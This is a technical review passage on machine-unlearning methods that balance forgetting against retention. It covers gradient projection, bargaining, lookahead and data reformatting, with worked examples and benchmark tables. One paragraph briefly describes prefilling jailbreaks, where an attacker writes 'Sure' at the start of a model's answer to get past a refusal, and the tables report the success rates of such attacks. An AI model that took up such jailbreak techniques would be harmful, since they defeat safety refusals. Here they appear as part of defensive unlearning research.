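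They apply the projection to each module of the network separately. The forget and retain gradients can conflict in one module and agree in another, just as they have opposite signs for the first weight in the example and matching signs for the second. With a single projection for the whole model, the agreement would offset the conflict. With GradDiff on WMDP biology, projecting by module gave 53.0% on MMLU and a single projection gave 51.0%, with about the same forgetting.

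Their own method, sign-align gradient optimization (SAGO), goes down to individual weights. If the two gradients have opposite signs for a weight, SAGO uses only the retain gradient there. If the signs match, it uses only the forget gradient:

$$d_i = \begin{cases} g_{f,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\, g_{r,i} \geq 0 \\ g_{r,i} & \text{if } g_{f,i}\, g_{r,i} < 0 \end{cases}$$

Xiao and colleagues reason that a weight with opposing gradients probably carries general knowledge, because moving it to restore the forgotten material would also help retention. Their method never moves a weight against the retain gradient.

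In the example, SAGO takes 2 from $g_r$ for the first weight, where the signs are opposite, and 2 from $g_f$ for the second, where they match, so it steps along (2, 2). The retain loss falls at a rate of 6, but the forget loss rises at a rate of 4, because the change in the first weight raises it faster than the change in the second lowers it. Scaling the retain part by 0.25 gives the step (0.5, 2), which lowers both losses. Xiao and colleagues tune these scaling factors, and in their WMDP cybersecurity run the average cosine between SAGO's step and the forget gradient was 0.17, so a typical step still helped with forgetting.

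They also state that SAGO's step always aligns more closely with the retain gradient than PCGrad's when both parts have equal weight, but this is not true in general. If $g_r = (1, 1)$ and $g_f = (0.1, -0.2)$, the gradients conflict, but the step's cosine with the retain gradient is 0.77 for SAGO and 0.99 for PCGrad. SAGO discards the retain gradient wherever the signs match, which greatly reduces alignment when the forget gradient is small.

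The table compares ordinary addition, one-sided PCGrad and SAGO for three forget losses, each paired with a retain loss. Xiao and colleagues tuned the methods to give them similar forget scores before comparing retention.

| | WMDP biology, % ↓ | MMLU, % ↑ | WMDP cybersecurity, % ↓ | MMLU, % ↑ | RWKU person ↓ | RWKU neighbors ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.4 | 59.8 | 44.4 | 59.8 | 83.2 | 85.1 |
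| GradDiff | 24.7 | 25.1 | 24.7 | 55.6 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| GradDiff, PCGrad | 24.5 | 53.0 | 27.0 | 58.5 | 2.3 | 18.8 |
| GradDiff, SAGO | 26.0 | 54.1 | 26.2 | 59.7 | 3.9 | 32.1 |
| NPO | 30.5 | 38.2 | 31.8 | 46.8 | 8.9 | 13.1 |
| NPO, PCGrad | 32.9 | 55.4 | 30.8 | 57.5 | 3.0 | 28.4 |
| NPO, SAGO | 30.0 | 56.0 | 29.6 | 58.5 | 5.4 | 41.7 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 | 26.7 | 31.4 | 51.4 | 9.0 | 44.9 |
| SimNPO, PCGrad | 28.7 | 56.4 | 31.1 | 57.9 | 13.3 | 53.5 |
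| SimNPO, SAGO | 28.2 | 57.4 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 12.9 | 56.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement on WMDP biology comes from PCGrad. When used with SimNPO, PCGrad raised MMLU from 26.7% to 56.4%, and SAGO added one more point. SAGO made a larger difference on RWKU, where it scored 13 points higher than PCGrad on neighboring facts with both GradDiff and NPO. With SimNPO, PCGrad and SAGO both preserved more neighboring facts but forgot less, as the score for the forgotten people rose from 9.0 to about 13. In the best RWKU result, the score on neighboring facts was still a third below the original.

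PCGrad has performed better than GRU, although the two use the same projection. Wang and colleagues report that GradDiff with GRU scored 30.0% on MMLU after unlearning biology, while Xiao and colleagues reached 51.0% with GradDiff and a single PCGrad projection. The runs differed in several ways, one of which was the gradient they projected. GRU projects the whole GradDiff gradient, including its retain part. In the example, it starts from the plain sum (−2, 3) and again arrives at (−1.6, 3.2), which leaves the retain loss unchanged. PCGrad adds the retain gradient after projecting, so it also repairs damage from earlier steps.

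### BLUR: forgetting first

Reisizadeh and colleagues reverse the priority. They formulate unlearning as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} L_r(\theta), \qquad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} L_f(\theta)$$

The lower level finds all the models that minimize the forget loss, and the upper level chooses the one among them with the lowest retain loss. Their method, BLUR (bi-level unlearning), approximates this by taking a full forgetting step and adding only the part of the retain gradient that is orthogonal to the forget gradient:

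$$d = \gamma\, g_f + g_r - \frac{g_f \cdot g_r}{\|g_f\|^2}\, g_f$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on forgetting and is unrelated to GRU's moving average. To first order, the forget loss falls at a rate of $\gamma\|g_f\|^2$, whatever the retain gradient is. Unlike PCGrad, BLUR projects even when the gradients agree, discarding a part of the retain gradient that would have helped with forgetting.

With $\gamma = 1$, BLUR steps along (−3.2, 3.6) in the example. The table compares this step with those of the other methods. The steps have different lengths, so the signs are more informative than the sizes.

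| | Step along | Forget loss falls at | Retain loss falls at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 3) | 14 | −1 |
| GRU | (−1.6, 3.2) | 12.8 | 0 |
| Original PCGrad | (−0.8, 4.8) | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| One-sided PCGrad plus retain | (0.4, 4.2) | 6.8 | 5 |
| SAGO | (2, 2) | −4 | 6 |
| BLUR | (−3.2, 3.6) | 20 | −2.8 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied BLUR to the losses of NPO and RMU. The table shows their results for forgetting 10% of the TOFU authors, the MUSE news articles and hazardous biology. KnowMem measures how well the model answers questions about the texts.

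| | TOFU forget quality ↑ | TOFU utility ↑ | News KnowMem, forgotten ↓ | News KnowMem, retained ↑ | WMDP biology, % ↓ | MMLU, % ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.60 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 63.7 | 58.1 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.59 | 33.1 | 55.0 | – | – |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.51 | 43.9 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.005 | 0.58 | 46.2 | 35.9 | 41.6 | 47.1 |
| BLUR with NPO | 0.91 | 0.55 | 29.0 | 46.7 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
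| RMU | – | – | – | – | 31.2 | 57.1 |
| BLUR with RMU | – | – | – | – | 26.9 | 57.0 |

Adding BLUR to NPO improved both forgetting and retention on all three benchmarks. With RMU, it lowered the biology score by four points with almost no loss of general knowledge. On the news articles, however, BLUR's PrivLeak was 109.5, within a tenth of a point of NPO's and far from the ideal of zero, so an outsider could still tell that the model had been trained on the articles.

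### Which objective should come first?

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that unlearning should put forgetting first and preserve utility with whatever capacity remains, because incomplete removal is unacceptable when the law requires a provider to delete something. They add that the reverse order worked badly on their datasets, but give no figures.

Xiao and colleagues argue that forgetting should proceed only where it does no harm, because the model already works and the unlearning request concerns only a small part of what it has learned. Zhou and colleagues also limit harm, but consider a limit of zero too strict.

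Giving either objective strict priority can lead to a bad result, because an unchanged model satisfies a requirement not to harm retention, and gradient ascent satisfies a requirement to minimize the forget loss. BLUR's two-level problem is poorly suited to common forget losses. The gradient-ascent loss has no minimum, so $\Theta$ is empty, and NPO's loss approaches its lower bound only as the probability of every forgotten answer goes to zero. The retrained reference still gives those answers some probability, so prioritizing forgetting can remove too much. The owner could avoid this by stopping at the reference's level of forgetting and improving retention from there, but would have to estimate that level without retraining.

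Reisizadeh and colleagues support the two-level formulation with an example meant to show that a weighted sum is not equivalent. The example has a single parameter, a retain loss of $(\theta-2)^2$ and a forget loss of $|\theta-1| + |\theta+1|$. The forget loss is lowest everywhere from −1 to 1, and within that range the retain loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$, which is the two-level solution. But a weighted sum also gives $\theta = 1$ when the forget loss is multiplied by any number from 1 upward, so the example shows only that the weight on forgetting must be large enough.

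A forgetting-first method with a small $\gamma$ can also take almost the same path as a retention-first method. When GRU, one-sided PCGrad and BLUR project across the whole model, each step is a weighted sum of $g_f$ and $g_r$. In the example, GRU uses 1.2 parts of $g_r$ to one of $g_f$, PCGrad uses 2.2, and BLUR uses 0.77. If BLUR's $\gamma$ is 0.5 instead of 1, its ratio becomes 1.25, close to GRU's, and both losses fall. Only the module-by-module and weight-by-weight rules produce steps that no single multiplier could.

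The experiments don't settle the dispute either. Xiao and colleagues report 53.5% on MMLU for BLUR with RMU after unlearning biology, below the 54.1% for SAGO with GradDiff. But the two methods used different forget losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of giving one objective priority. BLUR scored 57.0% in its own paper, with slightly better forgetting. GRU with NPO and a retain loss scored 50.3% in its own paper but 42.1% in Xiao and colleagues' test. These gaps between papers are larger than most differences between methods within one paper, so it's unclear whether the baselines were well tuned.

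### How far the guarantee holds

The retention-first methods all assume that a step with $g_r \cdot d \geq 0$ does not raise the retain loss, but this depends on several conditions that rarely hold in practice.

**Small steps.** With curvature included, the retain loss changes by about

$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta\, g_r \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\, d^\top H d$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the retain loss. GRU sets the first term to zero when there is conflict, so the second decides the outcome. If the curvature in the example is 10 in every direction, a GRU step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the retain loss by about 0.006. Adding the retain gradient, as one-sided PCGrad does, gives a negative first term that can offset this.

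Wang and colleagues prove that, under conditions on curvature and learning rate, the retain loss after one GRU step is no higher than after the same step without GRU. The retain loss could still rise from its value before the step. The original PCGrad theory, by Yu and colleagues, covers a different situation. They do not consider conflict harmful in itself. They prove that PCGrad lowers the total loss more than following the plain sum of the gradients if conflict and curvature are strong enough and the step is large enough, so the theorem provides no guarantee for small steps.

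PGU has this weakness to a lesser degree. If a retained input lies entirely within the protected subspace, a step of any size does not change the layer's output for it. The remaining error comes from roughly the 5% to 10% of the inputs' variation that PGU leaves unprotected.

**An accurate retain gradient.** The methods project against an estimate of $g_r$ from one or a few batches. Suppose the estimate is the true gradient plus noise that is orthogonal to both $g_f$ and $g_r$, which is roughly what random noise looks like in a model with billions of weights. If the noise is $k$ times as long as the true gradient, projection leaves a share

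$$\frac{k^2}{1+k^2}$$

of the true conflict in place. Noise that doubles the length of the estimate corresponds to $k^2 = 3$, so three quarters of the conflict remains. In the example, GRU's step would then raise the true retain loss at a rate of 4.5, compared with 6 without any correction. One-sided PCGrad would still lower it slightly, at a rate of 0.5, because it also adds the estimated retain gradient. SAGO needs the correct sign for every weight, and where noise exceeds the signal the sign is close to a coin toss.

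**Representative retained data.** Even the exact retain gradient is an average over examples, so a step can leave the average loss unchanged while changing the losses on individual examples. Suppose the retain set contains two facts with gradients (5, 0) and (−1, 2), whose average is (2, 1). GRU's step along (−1.6, 3.2) raises the loss on the first fact at a rate of 8 and lowers it on the second at the same rate. The retain loss stays the same, but the model is losing the first fact. PGU would protect both facts if their inputs lay within its subspace, but it would have fewer directions left for forgetting.

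GRU protects knowledge outside the retain set only insofar as it resembles the data inside. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of this data, and they propose a variant, TRU, for owners who have no retain data. TRU removes each forget example in a way meant to spare the other forget examples. These share language and format with the knowledge the model should keep, although they are a strange choice for protection because the model has to forget them too. On the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, TRU reached a utility of 0.53, compared with 0.49 for NPO without retain data, and forgot somewhat more.

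**A plain gradient step.** Language models usually train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale every weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. Wang and colleagues use AdamW with GRU, and Yu and colleagues recommend passing PCGrad's result to whatever optimizer is in use. If the optimizer multiplies entry $i$ of the step by a positive number $s_i$, the retain loss changes by about

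$$\Delta L_r \approx -\eta \sum_i s_i\, g_{r,i}\, d_i$$

Projection guarantees that the sum is not negative only when all the $s_i$ are equal. For GRU's step in the example, the two products $g_{r,i}\,d_i$ are −3.2 and 3.2, which cancel. Adam's first update divides each entry by its absolute value, turning (−1.6, 3.2) into (−1, 1). The products become −2 and 1, which sum to −1, so the retain loss rises.

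One-sided PCGrad avoids this problem here because both entries of its step, (0.4, 4.2), have the same signs as those of the retain gradient. It fails if the forget gradient is twice as long. With $g_f = (-8, 4)$, the step is (−1.2, 7.4), which should lower the retain loss at a rate of 5, but Adam's first update again turns it into (−1, 1), which raises the retain loss. BLUR's guarantee for the forget loss can fail in the same way.

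SAGO is less affected by this rescaling, because every product $g_{r,i}\,d_i$ is zero or positive and the sum can't become negative however the optimizer rescales the entries. But Adam also averages each entry over past steps. If SAGO's value for a weight is 2 in the first step and −1 in the second, because the retain gradient has changed sign, Adam's average, with its usual settings, is still 0.42. The update then conflicts with the current retain gradient, which SAGO is supposed to prevent.

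The rescaling problem has a fairly simple remedy, at least on paper. Writing $S$ for the diagonal matrix of the numbers $s_i$, a method could project with

$$d = g_f - \frac{g_f^\top S\, g_r}{g_r^\top S\, g_r}\, g_r$$

whenever $g_f^\top S\, g_r$ is negative. The rescaled step $Sd$ is then orthogonal to the retain gradient. This requires fixing $S$ before the projection, for example from earlier steps, and it does nothing about averaging over past steps, curvature or unrepresentative data.

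## Seeking updates that serve both objectives

Most projection methods protect one objective and improve the other only as far as that protection allows, even though a small step that lowers both losses nearly always exists. Other methods prioritize neither objective. Some combine the two gradients on equal terms, one looks for weights at which the gradients align, and others change the training data to reduce the conflict.

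### A bargain between two gradients

Wu and Harandi (2024), in *MUNBa*, treat every training step as a bargaining problem of the kind the mathematician John Nash studied in 1950. One player represents forgetting and the other represents retention, and they must agree on a step $d$ of limited length. Each player's gain is the rate at which the step lowers its loss. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the gains, which is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms:

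$$\max_{\|d\| \leq \epsilon}\ \log(g_r \cdot d) + \log(g_f \cdot d)$$

The logarithm goes to minus infinity as a gain approaches zero, so the solution always gives both players something.

Setting the derivative to zero gives a weighted sum, $d = \alpha_r g_r + \alpha_f g_f$, up to its overall length. Each multiplier is one divided by that player's gain. Writing this out gives two equations:

$$\alpha_r^2\|g_r\|^2 + \alpha_r\alpha_f\, g_r \cdot g_f = 1, \qquad \alpha_f^2\|g_f\|^2 + \alpha_r\alpha_f\, g_r \cdot g_f = 1$$

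Subtracting one from the other leaves $\alpha_r\|g_r\| = \alpha_f\|g_f\|$, so both gradients enter the sum at the same length. The solution is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\cos\varphi}}\left(\frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|} + \frac{g_f}{\|g_f\|}\right)$$

Wu and Harandi write the multipliers as $\frac{1}{\|g\|}\sqrt{(1-\cos\varphi)/\sin^2\varphi}$, plus a small constant to avoid division by zero. This is the same formula, because $\sin^2\varphi = (1-\cos\varphi)(1+\cos\varphi)$. Although the derivation uses game theory, the resulting method just scales both gradients to unit length, adds them and steps in the direction halfway between them.

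For the two-weight model with $g_r = (2, 1)$ and $g_f = (-4, 2)$, the unit gradients are (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0.45). Their sum is (0, 0.89), which the factor in front scales to (0, 1.41). The forget loss falls at a rate of 2.83 and the retain loss at 1.41. Each rate is 45% of the maximum possible for that loss alone with a step of this length.

The version that Wu and Harandi published at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025 multiplies the forget gradient by a different factor, $\sqrt{\sin^2\varphi\,(1-\cos\varphi)}\,/\,\|g_f\|$, which solves the two equations only when the gradients are orthogonal. In the example, it gives a step along (0.51, 1.16), which lowers the retain loss at a rate of 2.18 but the forget loss at only 0.28. If the cosine were below about −0.62, the forget loss would rise. The revised version has the correct formula but the same reported results for the image-and-text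 model CLIP, so it is unclear which formula the experiments used.

### The cost of equal lengths

Doubling the forget loss leaves MUNBa's step unchanged, so neither objective can dominate just because its gradient is longer. But a gradient's length often carries useful information. NPO, for example, avoids collapse because its gradient shrinks once an example has been forgotten, and scaling the gradient back to unit length removes that protection.

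The retain gradient has the opposite problem at the start of unlearning. Its true value may be close to zero then, and the estimate from a batch may be mostly noise. MUNBa gives this noise as much influence as the forget gradient. Wu and Harandi acknowledge that very small batches can destabilize training.

The update provably raises neither loss if the learning rate is at most $1/(L\alpha)$ for each multiplier $\alpha$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature. As the cosine between the two gradients approaches −1, the multipliers grow without bound, so the permitted learning rate shrinks to zero. The experiments use ordinary learning rates rather than ones set by this limit.

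The convergence proof mistakenly concludes that the step $d$ eventually vanishes, although it shows earlier that the length of $d$ is always $\sqrt{2}$. Halving the learning rate and assuming that both losses are bounded below, which gradient ascent's loss is not, would repair the result. Training then approaches a Pareto-stationary point, where no small step lowers both losses at a meaningful rate.

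MUNBa's guarantee of Pareto stationarity is weak for unlearning because it doesn't determine how much the model will forget. Before any unlearning, a model at a minimum of the retain loss is already Pareto-stationary, since no step can lower its retain loss, and a model that has forgotten everything can also be Pareto-stationary. MUNBa also has no multiplier that would let the model's owner choose how much it forgets.

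### MUNBa's results

The table gives the average distance from a retrained reference model over four measures: accuracy on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set, accuracy on test images, and the result of a membership attack. The CIFAR-10 tasks remove random images, while the face tasks remove whole identities from a classifier of 307 celebrities. Scissorhands, an earlier method by the same researchers, trims the weights most important to the forget set and then trains with projected gradients.

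| | CIFAR-10, 10% | CIFAR-10, 50% | Faces, 10% | Faces, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the rest | 2.78 | 6.70 | 49.06 | 49.46 |
| SalUn | 1.24 | 2.18 | 0.60 | 2.01 |
| Scissorhands | 1.62 | 3.29 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| MUNBa | 0.97 | 5.18 | 0.10 | 0.97 |

MUNBa came closest to the reference on the smaller forgetting requests but not on the larger ones. When it had to forget half of CIFAR-10, most of its gap came from the membership attack, where it scored 31.0 against 19.1 for the reference. It also trailed two other methods when a house-number classifier had to forget one digit, with a gap of 1.40 compared with 0.77 for the best method.

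Wu and Harandi also tested MUNBa on CLIP, which matches images with descriptions and can classify things it wasn't specifically trained to recognize. They fine-tuned its image encoder to forget one of 37 pet breeds. Accuracy on that breed fell from 52.2% to 2.5%, while accuracy on ImageNet's general photos fell from 60.1% to 59.4%. Fine-tuning only on the other breeds also reduced accuracy on the forgotten breed to 2.5%, but it lowered ImageNet accuracy to 56.1%, so MUNBa's advantage here was in retention. When three breeds had to be forgotten, the model trained with MUNBa still recognized 32.5% of their images. Scissorhands reduced this to 24.7% but cut ImageNet accuracy to 33.4%.

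MUNBa and SalUn performed almost equally well when removing ten object classes from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, with 99.9% and 99.8% of images free of the unwanted object and FIDs of 1.20 and 1.22. They differed more when removing nudity. SalUn left slightly less nudity on a standard set of risky prompts, but its FID on ordinary prompts was 25.1, while MUNBa's was 15.9, almost identical to the original model's. An attack that adds five tokens to each of 142 prompts recovered nudity in 3.5% of cases for MUNBa, 11.3% for SalUn and 73.2% for the older method ESD.

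None of these results isolates the effect of the bargaining rule, and the tables don't include a plain weighted sum of the same two losses. Wu and Harandi do plot MUNBa's gradients against those of weighted sums with five different weights, and show that MUNBa's step agrees better with both objectives and balances their contributions. But the formula guarantees both properties whenever the cosine between the two objectives' gradients is above −1, so the plots were almost certain to show them.

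### A forget loss that cannot run away

Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, change the forget loss as well as the way the gradients combine. Their method, RAUL, trains the classifier to respond to a forgotten image as if it had never seen it:

$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{f}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,p_{ref}(y)\right)\right]$$

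The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the classifier's predicted probabilities are from a reference distribution $p_{ref}$, and is zero when they match. One version uses a uniform reference, which gives each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability of 10%. The loss then lies between 0 and $\log 10$, or about 2.30, and starts at about 2.22 for a classifier that is 99% sure of its answer. The other version uses the classifier's average prediction over a set of held-out images as the reference.

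Neither target quite matches a retrained model's behavior. The retrained CIFAR-10 classifier recognizes about 94% of the forgotten images because it has learned the same classes from other images, and it is usually confident about images it has never seen. Averaging its predictions hides this confidence, since a confident "cat" and a confident "truck" average to an uncertain prediction. When classes are equally common, the average prediction on held-out images should also be close to uniform, so it is odd that the two versions behave quite differently.

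RAUL combines the gradients using Jacobian descent, which stacks them as the rows of a matrix, the Jacobian, and applies a rule called UPGrad. UPGrad replaces each gradient with the nearest direction that conflicts with neither objective, then averages the results. In the example, the forget gradient becomes (−1.6, 3.2) and the retain gradient becomes (0.8, 1.6), so the step is (−0.4, 2.4). The forget loss falls at a rate of 6.4 and the retain loss at 1.6. With two objectives, as here, the UPGrad step is always exactly half of the original PCGrad step. The two rules differ in direction only when there are three or more objectives.

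The researchers removed random CIFAR-10 images from a ResNet-18 and compared UPGrad with a fixed weighted sum.

| | Gap, 10% forgotten | Gap, 50% forgotten | Test accuracy, 50% forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0 | 0 | 79.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 16.90 | 49.19 | 42.2 |
| Random labels | 18.30 | 24.97 | 68.5 |
| SalUn | 8.72 | 15.32 | 84.8 |
| Uniform target, fixed sum | 3.24 | 10.70 | 92.5 |
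| Uniform target, UPGrad | 2.53 | 6.75 | 84.8 |
| Held-out target, fixed sum | 2.72 | 9.52 | 90.7 |
| Held-out target, UPGrad | 2.23 | 9.22 | 92.1 |

When 10% of the data is forgotten, UPGrad narrows the gap by 0.5 to 0.7 points. Moving from the older methods to RAUL with a fixed sum gives a much larger improvement, which suggests that the bounded loss and the retain loss used with it account for most of the gain. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it never combines an unbounded forget loss with UPGrad. Khosrowshahli and colleagues say that the bounded loss reduces gradient conflict, but they don't report cosine similarities between gradients.

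The table also makes the older methods look worse than they would at a well-chosen learning rate. Each score is an average over several learning rates, including some that ruin the model, so it partly measures how well a method tolerates a bad one. That is useful to know, but a model's owner would pick one good learning rate. Wu and Harandi report a gap of 1.24 for SalUn on nearly the same 10% task.

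The 50% results have a more serious problem, because the retrained reference reaches only 79.7% test accuracy, compared with 91.7% in *MUNBa*. UPGrad with the uniform target wins largely because its test accuracy dropped to 84.8%, closer to this weak reference. If the gaps were calculated from the average scores and the reference in *MUNBa*, the fixed sum would lead with the uniform target, with a gap of about 4.5 compared with about 5.4 for UPGrad. UPGrad would still lead with the held-out target, with a gap of about 3.0 compared with about 3.9 for the fixed sum.

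### Looking one step ahead

MUNBa and UPGrad take the gradients at the current weights as given and look for the best compromise. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, try to steer the model toward weights where less compromise is necessary. Their method, LUR, first takes a trial step that lowers the retain loss, and measures the forget loss after it:

$$\min_\theta\ L_r(\theta) + L_f(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \theta - \alpha\, g_r(\theta)$$

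The trial step only serves to evaluate the forget loss. The actual update changes $\theta$. For a small $\alpha$,

$$L_f(\theta - \alpha g_r) \approx L_f(\theta) - \alpha\, g_f \cdot g_r$$

Minimizing the left side therefore rewards a positive inner product between the gradients. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the gradients in the running example add a penalty of 0.06. If $g_r$ had the same length but pointed the same way as $g_f$, at (−2, 1), the penalty would become a reward of 0.10. LUR thus favors weights at which further training on the retained data doesn't bring back the forgotten material.

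Differentiating shows how this changes the update:

$$\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta') \approx g_f - \alpha\,(H_f\, g_r + H_r\, g_f)$$

$H_f$ and $H_r$ are the matrices of second derivatives of the two losses. $g_f$ and the last term add up to $(I - \alpha H_r)\,g_f$. Along a direction where the retain loss has curvature $h$, this multiplies the forget gradient by $1 - \alpha h$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, forgetting slows by 10% where the curvature is 10 and stops where it is 100. LUR therefore slows forgetting where it would soon raise the retain loss sharply, which a projection based only on the current gradients cannot detect. If $\alpha h$ exceeds 2, the factor reverses the gradient and makes it larger. This may partly explain why Patel and Qiu, who got their best results at 0.01, found a large $\alpha$ unstable.

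The reward depends on the inner product, so it can increase when the gradients get longer as well as when they align better. Patel and Qiu do show that the cosine similarity between the gradients stayed higher with LUR than with the ordinary objective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though only for one layer of the network.

They also trained with a plain sum of the same losses, without the trial step. This is a more direct test than anything in *MUNBa*. The first three columns show the gap from the retrained reference.

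| | Plain sum | LUR | SalUn | Test accuracy, plain sum | Test accuracy, LUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 3.15 | 0.89 | 2.15 | 93.7 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 3.51 | 2.62 | 2.18 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 4.28 | 3.96 | 10.45 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 15.64 | 8.07 | 8.54 | 70.0 | 63.0 |
| Faces, 10% | 0.17 | 0.10 | 2.93 | 86.3 | 86.6 |
| Faces, 50% | 18.70 | 0.95 | 14.45 | 45.2 | 91.6 |

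LUR has a smaller gap than the plain sum in every row, but not always for the reason the theory gives. On 10% of CIFAR-10, the plain sum misclassified 1.2% of the forget set, while LUR misclassified 5.5%, close to the reference's 5.2%, and lost a little test accuracy. On half of CIFAR-100, LUR forgot twice as much as the plain sum and lost seven points of test accuracy. A larger weight on the forget loss might have had the same effect in both cases.

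The better evidence comes from the 50% tasks on CIFAR-10 and faces, where forgetting was about equal and LUR retained more. The difference on faces is very large, but the plain sum's drop to 45.2% test accuracy may be due to a bad learning rate.

Comparing these methods across papers is unreliable, as SalUn's scores show. On half of the faces, SalUn has a gap of 2.01 in *MUNBa* and 14.45 here, even though the retrained reference has identical scores in both. MUNBa and LUR differ by less than 0.1 on three of the four tasks they share, and LUR is clearly ahead only on half of CIFAR-10. LUR also borrows a pruning step from Scissorhands, so its lead over SalUn can't all be credited to looking ahead.

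In a small diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, LUR removed a class completely with an FID of 9.76, compared with 11.25 for SalUn and 11.69 for the retrained model. On the ten object classes in Stable Diffusion, it reached 99.96% forgetting and an average FID of 0.98, both slightly better than MUNBa. It did worse with nudity, where the detector flagged only feet but the FID on ordinary prompts rose from 16.7 to 26.5.

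Computing the second derivatives increases memory use more than running time. Unlearning 10% of CIFAR-10 took 2.8 minutes and 4.5 gigabytes of memory, compared with 2.7 minutes and 3.4 gigabytes for SalUn.

### One format for every objective

Zhong and colleagues attribute much of the conflict between forgetting and retaining to the training data. A typical forget set contains book chapters, while the retain set contains short questions and answers, so the model has to learn different kinds of task at once. They put all the data into question-and-answer form, which turned the cosine similarity between the forget and retain gradients positive.

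A language model does the rewriting. It turns passages from the Harry Potter books into questions about single facts, writes matching questions from Wikipedia, and adds questions on neighboring subjects that the unlearned model should still answer. It writes examples of prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer, such as "Sure", to get past a refusal. It also pairs examples from either side of the boundary between what to forget and what to keep, such as a question about building a cyberweapon and one about ordinary computer security.

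Training is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model with an instruction telling it how to behave for that kind of question. The student receives only the question. The loss compares their logits for the next token over two short lists:

- **The teacher's top tokens.** Matching these teaches the student the desired answer.
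- **The student's own top tokens.** Matching these lowers the score of a token that the student still favors and the teacher does not.

If the teacher would refuse to name Harry Potter's school, "Hogwarts" might not be among its top tokens. A loss computed only over those tokens would then not include "Hogwarts".

The table shows results for the Harry Potter books. NGDiff, like MUNBa, scales the gradients to equal length, and MOLLM projects them. NGDiff and MOLLM both had to be extended from two objectives to three.

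| | Forgotten content ↓ | General questions ↑ | Neighboring subjects ↑ | Attack success, % ↓ | MMLU, % ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 32.1 | 84.3 | 57.3 | 70.5 | 60.8 |
| Fine-tuning on desired answers | 0.3 | 49.6 | 50.7 | 1.5 | 50.2 |
| NGDiff | 13.6 | 83.3 | 37.7 | 17.9 | 60.8 |
| MOLLM | 19.9 | 83.6 | 57.4 | 69.2 | 60.8 |
| Shared format and distillation | 2.7 | 78.1 | 58.5 | 12.5 | 59.2 |
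| Original model, correctly instructed | 2.1 | 80.1 | 58.5 | 6.7 | 60.7 |

The new method removes far more of the targeted knowledge than the two gradient methods, but lowers scores on general questions by about five points. On WMDP's cybersecurity task, it cut the score on hazardous questions from 68.5 to 8.1 and the attack success rate from 60.7% to 5.1%. The loss of other knowledge was greater there, with accuracy falling from 96.3% to 88.8% on neighboring subjects and from 59.9% to 56.9% on MMLU. Both final scores were slightly lower than with NGDiff or MOLLM.

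It is hard to tell whether the shared format explains the results, because the ablation changes only the distillation loss and never removes the format. A one-way loss, which uses only the teacher's list, still scored 3.2 on forgotten content and 74.0 on general questions, with the same 12.5% attack rate, so the second list is a small refinement. The same one-way loss did much worse with a teacher that received all the instructions at once, scoring 26.8 on neighboring subjects instead of 57.6. This suggests that the gains come from the data, the separate instructions, or both.

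The test also uses questions, and none of these scores measures whether the model can still continue a passage from the books, which a copyright holder might check first. At best, this training teaches the model to imitate the one in the last row of the table, which was instructed to withhold the information but still retains all of it.

### Leaving out retained data that conflicts

A shared format can also create conflict. *When Retain Constraints Conflict* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that make predictions from tables. Each row becomes a prompt listing column names and values, so all the prompts look alike. A patient whose record the model must forget may differ from a retained patient only by a few years of age, and preserving the model's response to the retained patient then makes it harder to change its response to the other.

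Their method, conflict-aware unlearning (CAU), decides before training which retained rows to stop protecting. For numerical columns, it measures a row's distance from the forget set as

$$D(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\left(\frac{x_a - \mu_a}{\sigma_a}\right)^2}$$

where $m$ is the number of columns, and $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of column $a$ in the forget set. Suppose the forgotten patients have an average age of 60 and an average blood pressure of 150, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. A retained patient aged 65 with a blood pressure of 140 is at a distance of 1. One aged 30 with a blood pressure of 110 is at 5.1.

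CAU then computes the same distance for the forgotten rows and sets the cutoff at a chosen percentile. It drops retained rows below the cutoff from the retain loss or gives them a smaller weight. When all columns are numerical and vary, the squared distances of the forgotten rows always average 1, so the first patient is about as close to the group as its own members are and would probably fall below the cutoff. CAU otherwise uses RMU's losses.

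The experiments use Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two diabetes datasets and one income dataset. Liu and colleagues sort the training rows into ten clusters and choose as the forget set either an isolated cluster or one that overlaps with the rest. As a control, they also drop the same number of retained rows at random, to separate the effect of choosing the rows from the effect of having fewer of them. CAU improved agreement with a retrained model most clearly when the overlap was high. In some cases with little overlap, simpler methods were sufficient.

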